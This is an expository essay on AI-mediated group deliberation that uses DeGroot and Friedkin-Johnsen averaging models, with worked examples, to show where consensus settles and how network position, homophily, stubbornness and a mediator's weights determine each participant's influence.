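# What consensus AI-mediated deliberation converges to, and whose influence it amplifies

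## The deliberation loop and how it can be modelled

In AI-mediated deliberation, a group of people discuss a question through an AI system, called the mediator. The participants first write down their opinions. The mediator then composes a summary or group statement, meant to represent the views of the whole group, and shows it to everyone. The participants criticise the statement or change their minds, then write again, and the mediator produces a new version from their new responses. One pass through these steps is a round. The organisers choose the number of rounds, and in practice they stop after a handful.

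Much of the appeal of AI mediation is scale, since a human facilitator can draft a common statement for five people but not for a thousand. Public bodies already use AI to process what citizens submit. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), which presents work done with the OECD, covers 50 cases from 22 countries and lists sorting and summarising citizens' comments among the most widespread uses. But a summary that goes only to officials does not complete the deliberation loop, because the dynamics begin when the people who commented get the text back and react to it.

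In several systems, participants respond to statements that AI has drafted from their contributions. The best known, the Habermas Machine, drafts a group statement from written opinions, collects written critiques and issues a revision (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*). *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports on a process with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. A language model turned the responses with the broadest support across groups into collective statements, and the participants then voted on them. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* introduces We the People, a project in which over 2,500 Americans answer in their own words, respond to their peers and vote on propositions that AI generates from the conversations.

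Other designs structure the loop differently. *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024) describes a large group split into conversations of four to seven people. An AI agent in each conversation picks out the main points and voices them in other conversations, so mediation is spread across many agents instead of one central mediator. On Pol.is, an older platform, people vote on each other's statements, and the platform maps the clusters of opinion. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf, contrasts this approach with systems that distil a single consensus text.

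Where does such a loop settle, and how much does each person's starting opinion affect the result? Mathematicians and social psychologists studied almost the same questions decades before language models existed, using models of people who repeatedly average each other's opinions.

### From an opinion to a number

Those models represent each opinion as a number. For a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the number can be a position between 0 (firmly against) and 1 (firmly in favour). For a factual question, it is an estimate, such as next year's sales of a phone, the size of an animal population, or the probability of a recession. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) treats both kinds of opinion in the same way and represents a person's views on several questions as a list of numbers, one for each question.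 Deliberation platforms often already collect similar data. For example, Konya and colleagues asked participants to rate every final statement on a five-point scale of agreement, which converts easily to positions of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

Converting opinions to numbers discards the reasons and the wording. Two people at 0.7 on the voting age may be there for incompatible reasons, and a statement that pleases one may repel the other. An episode from the peacebuilding process shows how much this loss can matter. Israeli Jewish participants had named "the justification for the attack on October 7th" as something they would not accept from the other side. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed the result, some worried that the rule would forbid any discussion of why the attack happened. The group concluded that justifying the attack means claiming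 it was morally right, while explaining it means analysing its causes, and that only justifying it was off limits. The disagreement shrank because the group split one question into two, without anyone having to move along a scale from 0 to 1.

In discussing measurement, Tessler and colleagues also argue that common ground often consists of new syntheses and framings, beyond a simple aggregate of the initial opinions. An averaging model cannot represent a new framing, but it can describe how positions on a fixed question shift over the rounds. The models here should be read as descriptions of those shifts.

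### The DeGroot rule

The standard model carries the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, who proposed it in 1974 as a way for experts to merge their probability judgments. The social psychologist John French had studied a special case in the 1950s, with a different aim: French wanted a measure of social power. In the DeGroot rule, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

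xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion after t rounds, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j's opinion. No weight is negative, and each person's weights, including the weight on their own opinion, add up to 1. In the basic model the weights stay the same from round to round.

Proskurnikov and Tempo work through a small case from French's model. Three people stand in a line. In each round, the two at the ends average their own opinion with the middle person's, and the middle person averages all three. Suppose the opinions along the line start at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. After one round they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.65, and after two they are 0.4, 0.483 and 0.575. They converge to about 0.486.

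A set of opinions that another round would leave unchanged is a fixed point. If everyone holds the same opinion there, the fixed point is a consensus. Other fixed points are possible: two people who listen only to themselves will stay apart for ever. When the process does lead to a consensus, the final opinion is a weighted average of the starting ones,

x* = s₁x₁(0) + s₂x₂(0) + … + sₙxₙ(0),

and the share sᵢ is person i's influence. The shares add up to 1. In French's line of three they are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, whatever the starting opinions. The middle person counts for half as much again as either neighbour, purely because both neighbours listen to the middle (the general name for this kind of advantage is centrality). That is why the group ended at 0.486, a little below the plain average of 0.5.

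A mediator fits into the same scheme. Suppose that its statement is a weighted average of current opinions, m(t) = α₁x₁(t) + … + αₙxₙ(t), where αⱼ is the mediator weight on person j, and that each person then moves some fraction βᵢ of the way towards the statement. Call that fraction the person's reliance. The new opinion is

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ)xᵢ(t) + βᵢm(t).

Substituting the first expression into the second gives the DeGroot rule again. Person i now puts weight βᵢαⱼ on every other person j, even if the two have never communicated. With the same three starting opinions, equal mediator weights and a reliance of one half for everybody, the first statement is 0.5 and the opinions move to 0.35, 0.45 and 0.7. The next statement and the eventual consensus are also 0.5. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a version in which people also listen to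 one another and the AI's output keeps part of its previous value.

The DeGroot rule is a crude model of how people update their opinions. A careful reasoner who reads a second group statement would notice that it partly repeats the first and includes their own earlier opinion, and would discount both, whereas a person who follows the rule counts them again at full weight. Jackson and Golub (2020), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, defend the simplification by arguing that fully rational updating becomes infeasible in large networks. They cite laboratory work in which people in networks of only three updated fairly well in some circumstances but had trouble with repeated observations and with indirect information of uncertain origin. A third-round AI summary contains both, so the DeGroot rule may suit this setting better than most.

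### Averages stay within the starting range

A weighted average of several numbers cannot be lower than the smallest or higher than the largest. If every person's new opinion is such an average, the lowest opinion can never fall and the highest can never rise. So a group that starts between 0.2 and 0.9 stays in that range for any network, any mediator weights and any number of rounds.

The restriction is tighter when people deliberate on several questions at once. *Multiagent Social Influence* (2025) proves by induction that each person's list of opinions stays inside the convex hull of the starting lists, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. Suppose one person rejects two proposals (0, 0) and another supports both (1, 1). Under the DeGroot rule, they can only end up on the straight line between these points, with equal support for the two proposals.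 They can never reach (1, 0), where the group adopts the first proposal and drops the second, even though each number is within range on its own. Real negotiators often strike bargains of this kind.

The property implies that if a real group ends outside its starting range, something other than averaging moved it, perhaps new information or an opinion the mediator introduced. It also implies that if all the participants overestimate a quantity, no choice of weights will bring the group to the true value.

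### The statement and the private opinions

The mediator's statement and people's private opinions can each settle in this loop, and it is easy to confuse the two.

The formulas above show that the mediator's statement can stop changing while the participants still disagree. If everyone's reliance is zero, so that nobody pays any attention to the mediator, its statement is the same weighted average in every round. The statement reaches a fixed point at once, but the participants disagree exactly as much as they did at the start. A stable text is therefore poor evidence of a consensus. The text can also change while opinions stay the same, if the mediator changes its weights or its wording between rounds. One can also judge a statement without measuring whether anyone's opinion changed. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) simulated Swiss lawmakers with AI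 agents built from their legislative records, let the agents deliberate, and examined whether their collective statements captured a broader range of the views within a party than the party's official communications did.

Endorsing the same statement need not bring people's opinions closer together. Each collective statement from the peacebuilding process had the agreement of at least 84% of the participants on each side, a striking result in the middle of a war. But people at 0.3 and 0.8 on some underlying question can both vote for a sentence they find acceptable without changing their positions. Such a statement is widely endorsed but is not a consensus in the sense defined above. For many purposes, such as a joint letter to world leaders, endorsement is all the organisers need.

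The opinions people report may also differ from the ones they hold. *An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions* (2018) represents each person's private and expressed opinions as separate numbers. The private opinion responds to what others express, and the expressed opinion shifts towards the average of what others express. The model settles quickly, and under certain conditions on the network, everyone ends with a gap between the two opinions. It also reproduces the results of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. A mediator reads only the expressed opinion. Anonymity should reduce the pressure to conform, and Tessler and colleagues consider the lack of direct contact between participants an advantage of their design, but a group statement presented as everyone's view could also exert some pressure.

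### The informed benchmark

Judging a loop requires a standard to compare its consensus with, and factual questions have a natural one. Suppose that a quantity has a true value and that each participant starts with an independent estimate, correct on average but subject to some error. The informed benchmark is the result of pooling all these initial estimates with the statistically right weights. Acemoglu and colleagues call the distance between this benchmark and the group's actual consensus the learning gap.

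When everyone's information is equally good, the right weights are equal and the benchmark is the plain average. In French's line of three, the consensus was 0.486 and the benchmark was 0.5, a learning gap of 0.014. Unequal influence adds little expected error in this example. If each estimate has an error variance (average squared error) of 1, the variance is 0.333 for the plain average and 0.347 for the consensus.

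When some people know more than others, the plain average is no longer the best. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) gives the optimal weights for independent estimates without systematic bias: each person should count in proportion to 1 divided by the variance of their error. Take two people with error variances of 1 and 4. The inverses are 1 and 0.25, which add up to 1.25, so the weights are 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The variance of any weighted average is the sum of the squared weights times the individual variances, which makes it easy to compare the alternatives:

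| Weight on the better-informed person | Weight on the other | Variance of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.60 |

Equal weighting does worse here than ignoring the less informed person. Ignoring them is still a mistake, since even a poor estimate carries some independent information. Reversing the best weights more than triples the error. So neither equal influence nor deference to the expert is automatically the right goal for a mediator on a factual question.

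However, the mediator isn't given the variances. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* points out that people tend to judge expertise by reputation, age or gender, and are unlikely to work out how competent every other member is. The paper also shows that the weighted average still beats the plain average if each person's weight lies between the equal share and the optimal weight, unless all the weights are equal. The mediator can therefore improve on equal weighting by adjusting the weights cautiously in the right direction, even if it gets the size of the adjustments wrong.

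The simple formula needs the errors to be independent and unbiased, and both conditions can easily fail in a public debate. People who read the same newspaper make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them may hold little more information than ten. If all the participants share a bias of the same size, changing the weights does not reduce it. The informed benchmark is therefore the best estimate that weighting could have produced from the participants' information, and it can still be wrong. The learning gap measures only how far the process fell short of that benchmark.

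### Questions without a true value

The question of whether a country should lower its voting age has no true value in the statistical sense. Opinions on it therefore have no error variances, there are no optimal weights, and the group's end point cannot miss the informed benchmark. We can still ask whether the result represents the participants fairly.

Fairness has more than one reasonable meaning, and the choice of meaning can change which statement ranks higher. Konya and colleagues expected unequal numbers from the different sides and did not want to turn anyone away, so they chose measures that give each side the same power regardless of its size. One of these scores a statement by the lowest rate of agreement in any group. If 90 people from one side and 30 from the other vote on two statements, the first might win the agreement of 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller, and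 the second 80% of both. The first statement then ranks higher by head count (86% to 80%), but the second ranks higher on the lowest-group measure (80% to 60%). Data on the participants' accuracy could not settle which ranking is correct, because the two measures rest on different ideas of equality, one between persons and the other between groups.

A third idea is to produce a set of statements instead of a single one. According to *Habermolt*, Fish and colleagues (2025) work out guarantees for a set that represents free-form opinions proportionally.

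Most political questions mix the two kinds. A participant's position on the voting age may rest partly on a forecast of how many sixteen-year-olds would vote and partly on a view of what citizenship is for. Only the forecast has an informed benchmark, but the participant gives the mediator both in a single paragraph or number. An organiser who wants to know whether the group reasoned well would have to ask for the forecast separately.

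## Theorems on where repeated averaging ends

The basic theorems concern people who listen only to one another, with no mediator. They establish when the DeGroot rule leads to a consensus and how much each person's starting opinion contributes to it.

### When opinions converge

According to Jackson and Golub, a group reaches a consensus from any starting opinions if everybody hears everybody else, directly or through intermediaries, and the opinions do not cycle. Among the people with the lowest opinion, at least one must listen to somebody with a higher opinion, or they would be cut off from the rest. That person's opinion rises. Likewise, the opinion of at least one person at the top falls, and over time the gap between the highest and lowest opinions shrinks to zero.

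Two people are enough to produce cycling. If each adopts the other's opinion in every round, a pair at 0.2 and 0.8 will keep swapping places. In a larger network, whether opinions converge depends on its loops, meaning chains of listening that return to the person they started from. In one of Jackson and Golub's examples, person A splits their attention equally between B and C, B listens only to A, and C listens only to B. The loops have two and three steps, and the opinions converge, with influences of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. If C listens to A instead, every loop has an even number of steps and the opinions can swing back and forth forever. The general condition for convergence is that the lengths of the loops share no common factor above 1. Anyone who gives some weight to their own current opinion forms a loop of one step, which meets this condition. Most people do give it some weight, so cycling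 should be rare in practice.

Networks in which some people cannot reach others are more common. Suppose the staff of two newspapers talk only to their own colleagues, and the readers in a town follow both papers. Each newsroom reaches its own consensus, and every reader ends up with some mixture of the two. The readers' starting opinions have no influence on anyone's final opinion, including their own. Jackson and Golub prove that, in general, only people inside groups that listen to no outsiders have any influence in the limit, and everyone else ends up with a mixture of those groups' conclusions.

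### Influence as an eigenvector

W is the table of listening weights, with a row for each listener and a column for each person heard. We can find the influences s₁, …, sₙ by a short argument, without running any rounds.

Let the group average once and then treat the new opinions as if they were the starting ones. The consensus cannot change, because the group is on the same path and has merely begun one step later. So the influences must give the same answer when applied to the opinions before the round and after it, whatever those opinions are. That is possible only if

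s = sW, or written out, sⱼ = s₁w₁ⱼ + s₂w₂ⱼ + … + sₙwₙⱼ.

A row of numbers that stays the same when multiplied by a matrix is a left eigenvector of that matrix with eigenvalue 1. Under the convergence conditions, exactly one such row has entries that add up to 1. In this row, each person's influence is the sum of the influences of those who listen to them, each multiplied by the weight that the listener gives them. For the same weight, a more influential listener therefore adds more to a person's influence. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive, uses a closely related calculation.

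Take three people in a line, with these listening weights:

| Listener | Weight on left | Weight on middle | Weight on right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Middle | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| Right | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The column for the left-hand person gives s₁ = ½s₁ + ¼s₂, so s₂ is twice s₁. By symmetry, s₂ is also twice s₃. Since the three add up to 1, the influences are ¼, ½ and ¼. If the starting opinions are 0, 0.9 and 0.3, the consensus is ¼ × 0 + ½ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.3 = 0.525, compared with a plain average of 0.4.

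The opinions are 0.45, 0.525 and 0.6 after one round and 0.4875, 0.525 and 0.5625 after two, so the distance to the consensus halves each time. The consensus depends a good deal on the seating, even if nobody becomes better informed, louder or more persuasive. The same three opinions would lead to 0.3 with the person at 0 in the middle, and to 0.375 with the person at 0.3 in the middle.

If all listening is mutual and everyone divides their attention equally among their contacts, each person's influence is proportional to their number of contacts. In French's line of three, where people count themselves among their contacts, the three people have 2, 3 and 2 contacts, so their influences are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7.

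### Persuasion bias

The middle person's advantage comes from a mistake. In French's line, everyone splits their attention equally, and the opinions again start at 0, 0.9 and 0.3. If these are equally good estimates of some quantity, the informed benchmark is their average, 0.4. In the first round, the middle person averages all three and moves to 0.4. The people at the ends, who have each heard only one neighbour, move to 0.45 and 0.6.

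After one round, the middle person has heard everybody and holds 0.4, the best available answer. If everyone understood the network, the two people at the ends would realise this and adopt 0.4, and the process would end. Under the DeGroot rule, they instead average 0.4 with their own numbers, and the middle person averages theirs in turn. Because both of those numbers already include half of the middle person's original 0.9, the middle person moves up to 0.483, and the group eventually settles at about 0.471 rather than 0.4.

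*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) calls this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". The first round of averaging is defensible because the starting estimates are independent. The mistake is applying the same weights in later rounds, when the opinions are no longer independent. The model implies that a person's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are, though laboratory tests of this prediction have had mixed results.

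Repeated averaging preserves the plain average of the group's opinions when the weights each person receives, including the weight from themselves, add up to 1, the same total that each person gives out. The worked example with influences of ¼, ½ and ¼ fails this condition because the middle person receives 1.5 and the other two receive 0.75 each. *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi, 2009) describes a process that meets it automatically. People meet in pairs, and both move to the midpoint of their two opinions. One person's opinion rises by as much as the other's falls, so the group's average never changes and the consensus is the plain average, however often the same people meet.

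DeMarzo and colleagues also show that when a group discusses many issues at once, people's disagreements line up along a single left-right spectrum. In the worked example, after one round the middle person stands exactly halfway between the other two on every issue, whatever the three thought at the start. Before the discussion, the pattern of disagreement could have varied from issue to issue. Afterwards, anyone who knows that the left-hand person is the dove on defence and the hawk on taxes can place the other two on both issues. This pattern comes from the seating, though an observer might mistake it for a shared ideology.

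### When a large group learns the truth

For a group of fixed size, the consensus matches the informed benchmark only if the weights satisfy an exact condition, which real networks will rarely meet. Jackson and Golub study a weaker requirement, that the consensus approach the truth as the group grows. When everyone starts with an independent, unbiased estimate of the truth, this happens if and only if the largest individual influence shrinks to zero.

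Since the starting errors are independent, the variance of the consensus is s₁²v₁ + s₂²v₂ + … + sₙ²vₙ, where sᵢ is person i's influence and vᵢ is their error variance. Let s be the largest influence and v the largest variance. Replacing one factor of each squared influence by s and each variance by v cannot make the sum smaller, and since the influences add up to 1, the result is at most sv. If nobody has more than 1% of the influence, the variance of the consensus is therefore at most 1% of the least accurate individual's, and its typical error is at most a tenth of theirs. As s goes to zero, so does the variance. But if some person keeps an influence of 20% however large the group becomes, a fifth of that person's error stays in the consensus.

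A star network shows the failure. Each follower gives a share a of their attention to the person at the centre and keeps the rest for their own opinion. The centre gives a share b to the followers as a whole. The centre's influence is then a/(a + b), regardless of the number of followers. If the followers give the centre 10% and the centre gives back 10%, the centre has half the influence, whether the group has ten members or ten million. If the centre gives back only 1%, its influence is 91%, even though each follower still gives it only 10% of their attention.

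The influential person need not be conspicuous. In another of Jackson and Golub's examples, people stand in a line and each puts most of their weight on the person in front and a little on the person behind, while the first in line mostly keeps their own opinion. If those weights are 80% and 20%, the person at the front of a long line has three quarters of the total influence, the next about 19% and the third under 5%. Only one other person listens directly to the person at the front, so counting followers would not reveal that influence.

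A small group can spoil learning in the same way as one individual. If everyone outside a panel of five gives the panel at least 20% of their attention, the panel's combined influence is at least 0.2/1.2, or one sixth, however large the society is. Jackson and Golub identify two conditions that rule out such failures in large networks. Small groups must not receive vastly more attention than they give, which excludes the star, and they must spread some of their attention widely, which excludes the line. Under these conditions, which are far weaker than exact equality of influence, people who double-count everything they hear can still get very close to the truth together.

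The optimism depends on everyone starting with an estimate. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) examines networks in which only some people do, and the rest adopt an opinion when one reaches them. People adopt the opinion of the informed person nearest to them in the network, so the weight of each informed person's information depends roughly on the size and connections of the group that adopts their opinion. A network that would pass Jackson and Golub's test may therefore use only a fraction of the available information. This model seems more realistic than the standard one for public deliberation on a technical subject, where most participants probably arrive without a view.

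### Homophily and the speed of agreement

How fast a group agrees doesn't show whether it is right. A group settles in one round if everyone gives equal weight to everyone, or if everyone listens only to the same person. A large group ends up close to the truth in the first case but adopts that person's error in the second. Jackson and Golub pair these cases with two slow ones, in which people keep nearly all the weight on their own opinion and give the small remainder either to everybody equally or to one person. The large group again gets close to the truth in the first case and does not in the second.

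The main obstacle to speed is homophily, the tendency of people to listen mostly to others in their own group. Suppose that a population consists of two equally large camps. Each person gives a share h of their attention to their own camp, spread evenly over its members, and the remaining 1 − h to the other camp. In each round, the gap between the camps' average opinions shrinks by a factor of 2h − 1. (This factor is the second-largest eigenvalue of W, which governs the speed of convergence in other networks too.)

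| Attention within own camp | Gap left after 3 rounds | Rounds until 1% of the gap is left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 1 |
| 75% | 12.5% | 7 |
| 90% | 51% | 21 |
| 99% | 94% | 228 |

The camps reach the same consensus in every row, and everybody has equal influence on it. Homophily changes only how long this takes. But if the process stops after three rounds, the outcome depends heavily on homophily. When 90% of attention stays inside the camps, about half the original disagreement remains, so the theorems about the eventual consensus are of little use for predicting what the organisers will see.

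The calculation does not depend on the size of the camps or on how many contacts each person has. Golub and Jackson (2008), in *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks*, prove a general result of this kind for large random networks. Homophily substantially slows repeated averaging, but the density of connections makes no difference once it exceeds a low threshold, so giving people more contacts of the same kind does not speed up agreement. By contrast, density matters and homophily has no effect when messages are broadcast or travel along the shortest path.

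Two related models show that the outcome depends on how people learn. In the first, people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own, so who listens to whom changes as opinions move. Groups can then stop listening to each other and settle permanently into separate clusters, whereas fixed homophily only delays consensus. *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (2026) analyses the second model, in which people learn by watching what happens to others who take a risky action. Homophily can help there if a person's own group tries the action often, because this produces plenty of evidence. It does harm if the group rarely tries the action, because its members then see little evidence and herd towards the safe choice.

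### People who stay anchored

All the DeGroot results share an awkward prediction: a connected group that keeps talking will agree completely. Real groups often don't. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, explain lasting disagreement with one additional term. In every round people average the opinions around them, as before, but they also keep some weight on the opinion they started with:

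x(t+1) = (1 − λ)Wx(t) + λx(0).

Here x(t) is the list of everyone's opinions after t rounds, and λ is the strength of the anchoring. With λ = 0 this is the DeGroot rule, and with λ = 1 nobody changes their opinion. An anchored person acts like a DeGroot participant with one extra contact who always holds that person's original opinion.

To find the fixed point, set x(t+1) and x(t) to the same value x* and solve:

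x* = λ(I − (1 − λ)W)⁻¹x(0),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. Expanding the inverse makes the formula easier to read. The fixed point is a blend of the opinions that the group would hold under the DeGroot rule after 0, 1, 2, 3 and more rounds, with weights λ, λ(1 − λ), λ(1 − λ)² and so on. Strong anchoring favours the early rounds, when people still disagree. Weak anchoring favours the late ones.

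With an anchoring of 0.2, the line of three with starting opinions of 0, 0.9 and 0.3 ends as follows:

| Person | Weight on left's starting opinion | Weight on middle's | Weight on right's | Final opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Middle | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Right | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The three people still disagree, although the range of their opinions has narrowed from 0.9 to 0.2. Each person's influence now varies with whom they are influencing. The left-hand person counts for 47% of their own final opinion and 13% of the opinion at the other end. Friedkin and Johnsen prove that as anchoring goes to zero, the rows become identical and the DeGroot consensus returns. They conclude that the same process produces both conformity and conflict, which sociological theorists had long treated as separate subjects, and that the network and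 the starting opinions determine which one occurs. *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (2017) extends the model to networks that change over time and also treats attachment to initial opinions as a cause of disagreement.

Later versions of the model give each person their own level of anchoring, and small differences in it can have large effects. Suppose the two people at the ends of the line have 2% anchoring and the middle person has none. After five rounds, all three opinions are between 0.49 and 0.52, and an organiser could reasonably conclude that the group had agreed on about 0.5. If they continue, their opinions drift slowly down to about 0.15, the midpoint between the starting opinions at the two ends. The middle person's starting opinion of 0.9, which had the greatest influence under the DeGroot rule, has no effect on this final value,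 because each round dilutes it slightly while the other two people add back a little of their original views. The drift takes about 69 rounds to cover half the distance, so it would hardly matter in a short deliberation but might matter a great deal in a process that ran continuously.

### Participants who never move

Complete stubbornness is the extreme case of anchoring. Suppose the right-hand person in the line always stays at 0.3, while the other two follow the DeGroot rule. After five rounds, the other two have moved to 0.42 and 0.39. Both eventually converge to 0.3, so the stubborn person's influence has risen from ¼ to 1.

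Jackson and Golub's result on groups that listen to no outsiders covers this case, because a person who listens to nobody else is such a group of one. If everyone else hears the stubborn person at least indirectly, the whole network converges to that person's opinion, whether or not it is accurate. This holds for a network of any size and for any weight above zero that others give the stubborn person, although a low weight slows the convergence.

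Few people are that immovable, and the model of misinformation by Acemoglu and colleagues allows for a milder kind of stubbornness. People meet in pairs, and most move to the midpoint of their two opinions. Some are "forceful", meaning that in some of their meetings they keep their opinion while the other person shifts towards it. A forceful participant might be a media outlet with many followers, or someone who looks like everyone else but doesn't take in what others say. In the model, even forceful people occasionally learn from somebody, and this ensures that the group always reaches a consensus. The consensus opinion depends on the chance order of the meetings, but on average it leans towards the opinions of the forceful people and of those they listen to.

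The size of this distortion depends on the network. Acemoglu and colleagues bound it by the total amount of forceful influence per person, divided by a measure of how quickly opinions mix (one minus the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix describing the meetings). When opinions mix quickly, the rest of society moderates a forceful person's views before those views spread far. When society consists of separate clusters, forceful people hear mainly from those they have already persuaded, who do not moderate their views. Clustering, which only slows agreement between the two equal camps, therefore also shifts the end point when forceful people are present.

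Who gains influence also depends on where a forceful person sits in the network. One of their examples has six people in two clusters of three, with a single link between the clusters and one forceful person. If the forceful person influences a neighbour in their own cluster, their expected influence rises from the equal share of 16.7% to about 19.7%, the neighbour's falls to 13.7%, and the other four stay at 16.7%. If the forceful person is at the link and influences the person on the other side, all three members of the first cluster rise to 20.8% and all three in the second fall to 12.5%. The forceful person's two companions gain as much as the forceful person does because the three opinions blend before they cross the link.

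If two or more people never move and they disagree, there is no consensus. Under the DeGroot rule, the others settle at fixed positions in between. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, study the version with random meetings, where opinions never settle. Their simplest case has one ordinary person between two stubborn ones, at 0 and 1. At each meeting, the ordinary person moves halfway towards whichever stubborn person they meet. They get close to one end after a run of meetings with the same person, then move back when they meet the other. In the long run, they are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

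The averages over time are still predictable. In a line of four people, with stubborn people at the ends holding opinions 0 and 1, the two in the middle fluctuate around 1/3 and 2/3. Each ordinary person's long-run average is a weighted average of their contacts' long-run averages, with the stubborn opinions held fixed. Ordinary people's starting opinions do not affect the result. This is easiest to see when people copy the opinion of whomever they meet. Any opinion can then be traced back from person to person, and if the process has run long enough, the trail ends at a stubborn person.

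Polls of such a group would find ordinary people holding a range of views, with some changing sides from one month to the next. All these views would be mixtures of what the stubborn few thought at the start, even though the disagreement might look like a healthy debate. Acemoglu and colleagues show that in large networks where opinions mix quickly relative to the number of links to stubborn people, nearly everyone's opinion has about the same long-run average and fluctuates by about the same amount, regardless of their location in the network. People may still disagree widely at any particular moment.

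## A neutral mediator at the centre: its weights and people's stubbornness

The theorems above describe people who listen to one another. In the simplest form of AI-mediated deliberation, participants hear only the mediator and learn about the rest of the group only through its statement. The Delphi method used this arrangement before AI mediators did. As the review *Forecasting* (2020) describes it, experts send in anonymous forecasts, a facilitator returns a statistical summary, and the experts can revise their forecasts before the next round.

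The mediator in this section is neutral, meaning that it averages what people tell it and adds no opinion of its own, unlike the systems in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), which can alter an opinion before anyone else sees it. The formulas and numbers below are new calculations with the standard models, except for results credited to a named work. None of them comes from measurements of a real mediator.

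### Mediator weight divided by reliance

In each round the mediator's statement is m = α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ, and person i moves by βᵢ(m − xᵢ). Multiply each person's movement by αᵢ/βᵢ and it becomes αᵢ(m − xᵢ). Now add these up over the whole group. The mediator weights sum to 1, so the total is m − (α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ), which is m − m, or zero. The quantity

(α₁/β₁)x₁ + (α₂/β₂)x₂ + … + (αₙ/βₙ)xₙ

therefore stays the same in every round, however much the individual opinions move. At the consensus everyone holds the same opinion x*, so this quantity equals x* times the sum of the ratios. Setting that equal to its starting value gives each person's influence:

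sᵢ = (αᵢ/βᵢ) / (α₁/β₁ + … + αₙ/βₙ).

Halving your reliance on the mediator raises your influence exactly as much as doubling the weight the mediator gives you. This is because the mediator reads everyone's opinions again in each round. A person who has hardly moved submits nearly the same opinion as before, while the others submit opinions that already contain part of the mediator's last statement.

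*Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025) proves the general version for any connected network, where a person's influence is proportional to their centrality divided by one minus the weight they put on their own current opinion. When everybody hears only the mediator, a person's centrality is the weight the mediator gives them. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (Tian, Wang and Bullo, 2022) derives a ratio of the same form and points out that the model suits the Delphi method, because only the moderator needs to know the weights.

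In one example, five people have equal mediator weights of 0.2. Four start at 0 and have a reliance of 0.5. The fifth starts at 1 and has a reliance of 0.1.

| Rounds completed | The four | The fifth | Mediator's next statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.920 | 0.264 |
| 2 | 0.182 | 0.854 | 0.316 |
| 5 | 0.350 | 0.720 | 0.424 |
| 10 | 0.479 | 0.617 | 0.507 |
| Limit | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 |

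The ratio α/β is 0.4 for each of the four and 2 for the fifth, so the fifth person has 2/3.6 of the influence, or 56%, and each of the others has 11%. Since the others all start at 0, the last column also gives the fifth person's share of each statement. On a yes-or-no question divided at 0.5, the statement would start clearly on the side of the four and move to the fifth person's side after ten rounds.

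An auditor who compared the statements with the opinions that went into them would find nothing wrong, because the mediator weights everybody equally in every round. If the mediator had instead given the fifth person a weight of 56%, and all five had been equally willing to move, the first statement would have been 0.556 and would have stayed there. Biased weights are visible in the first statement, but the effect of stubbornness builds up over the rounds.

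### When stubbornness improves the answer

On a factual question, it might be good for one person in five to have 56% of the influence. The informed benchmark weights each independent, unbiased estimate by 1/vᵢ, where vᵢ is the person's error variance. The loop reproduces those weights if αᵢ/βᵢ is proportional to 1/vᵢ, which requires βᵢ to be proportional to αᵢvᵢ. If the mediator weights everyone equally, each person's reliance on it must be proportional to their error variance. Somebody with a fifth of the others' variance should rely on it a fifth as much. Only the proportions affect the end point, so doubling everyone's reliance just gets the group there sooner.

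The five-person example meets this condition if the fifth person's variance is one fifth of the others'. The table compares that case with two other cases, giving the error variance of the plain average of the starting estimates, the consensus the loop reaches, and the benchmark.

| Fifth person's variance | Each other person's variance | Plain average | Consensus | Informed benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
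| 1 | 5 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.59 | 0.24 |

The loss in the last row is much larger than the gain in the first. The fifth person's stubbornness beats the plain average only if the others' variance is at least 2.4 times the fifth person's, so being slightly better informed does not justify being five times harder to move.

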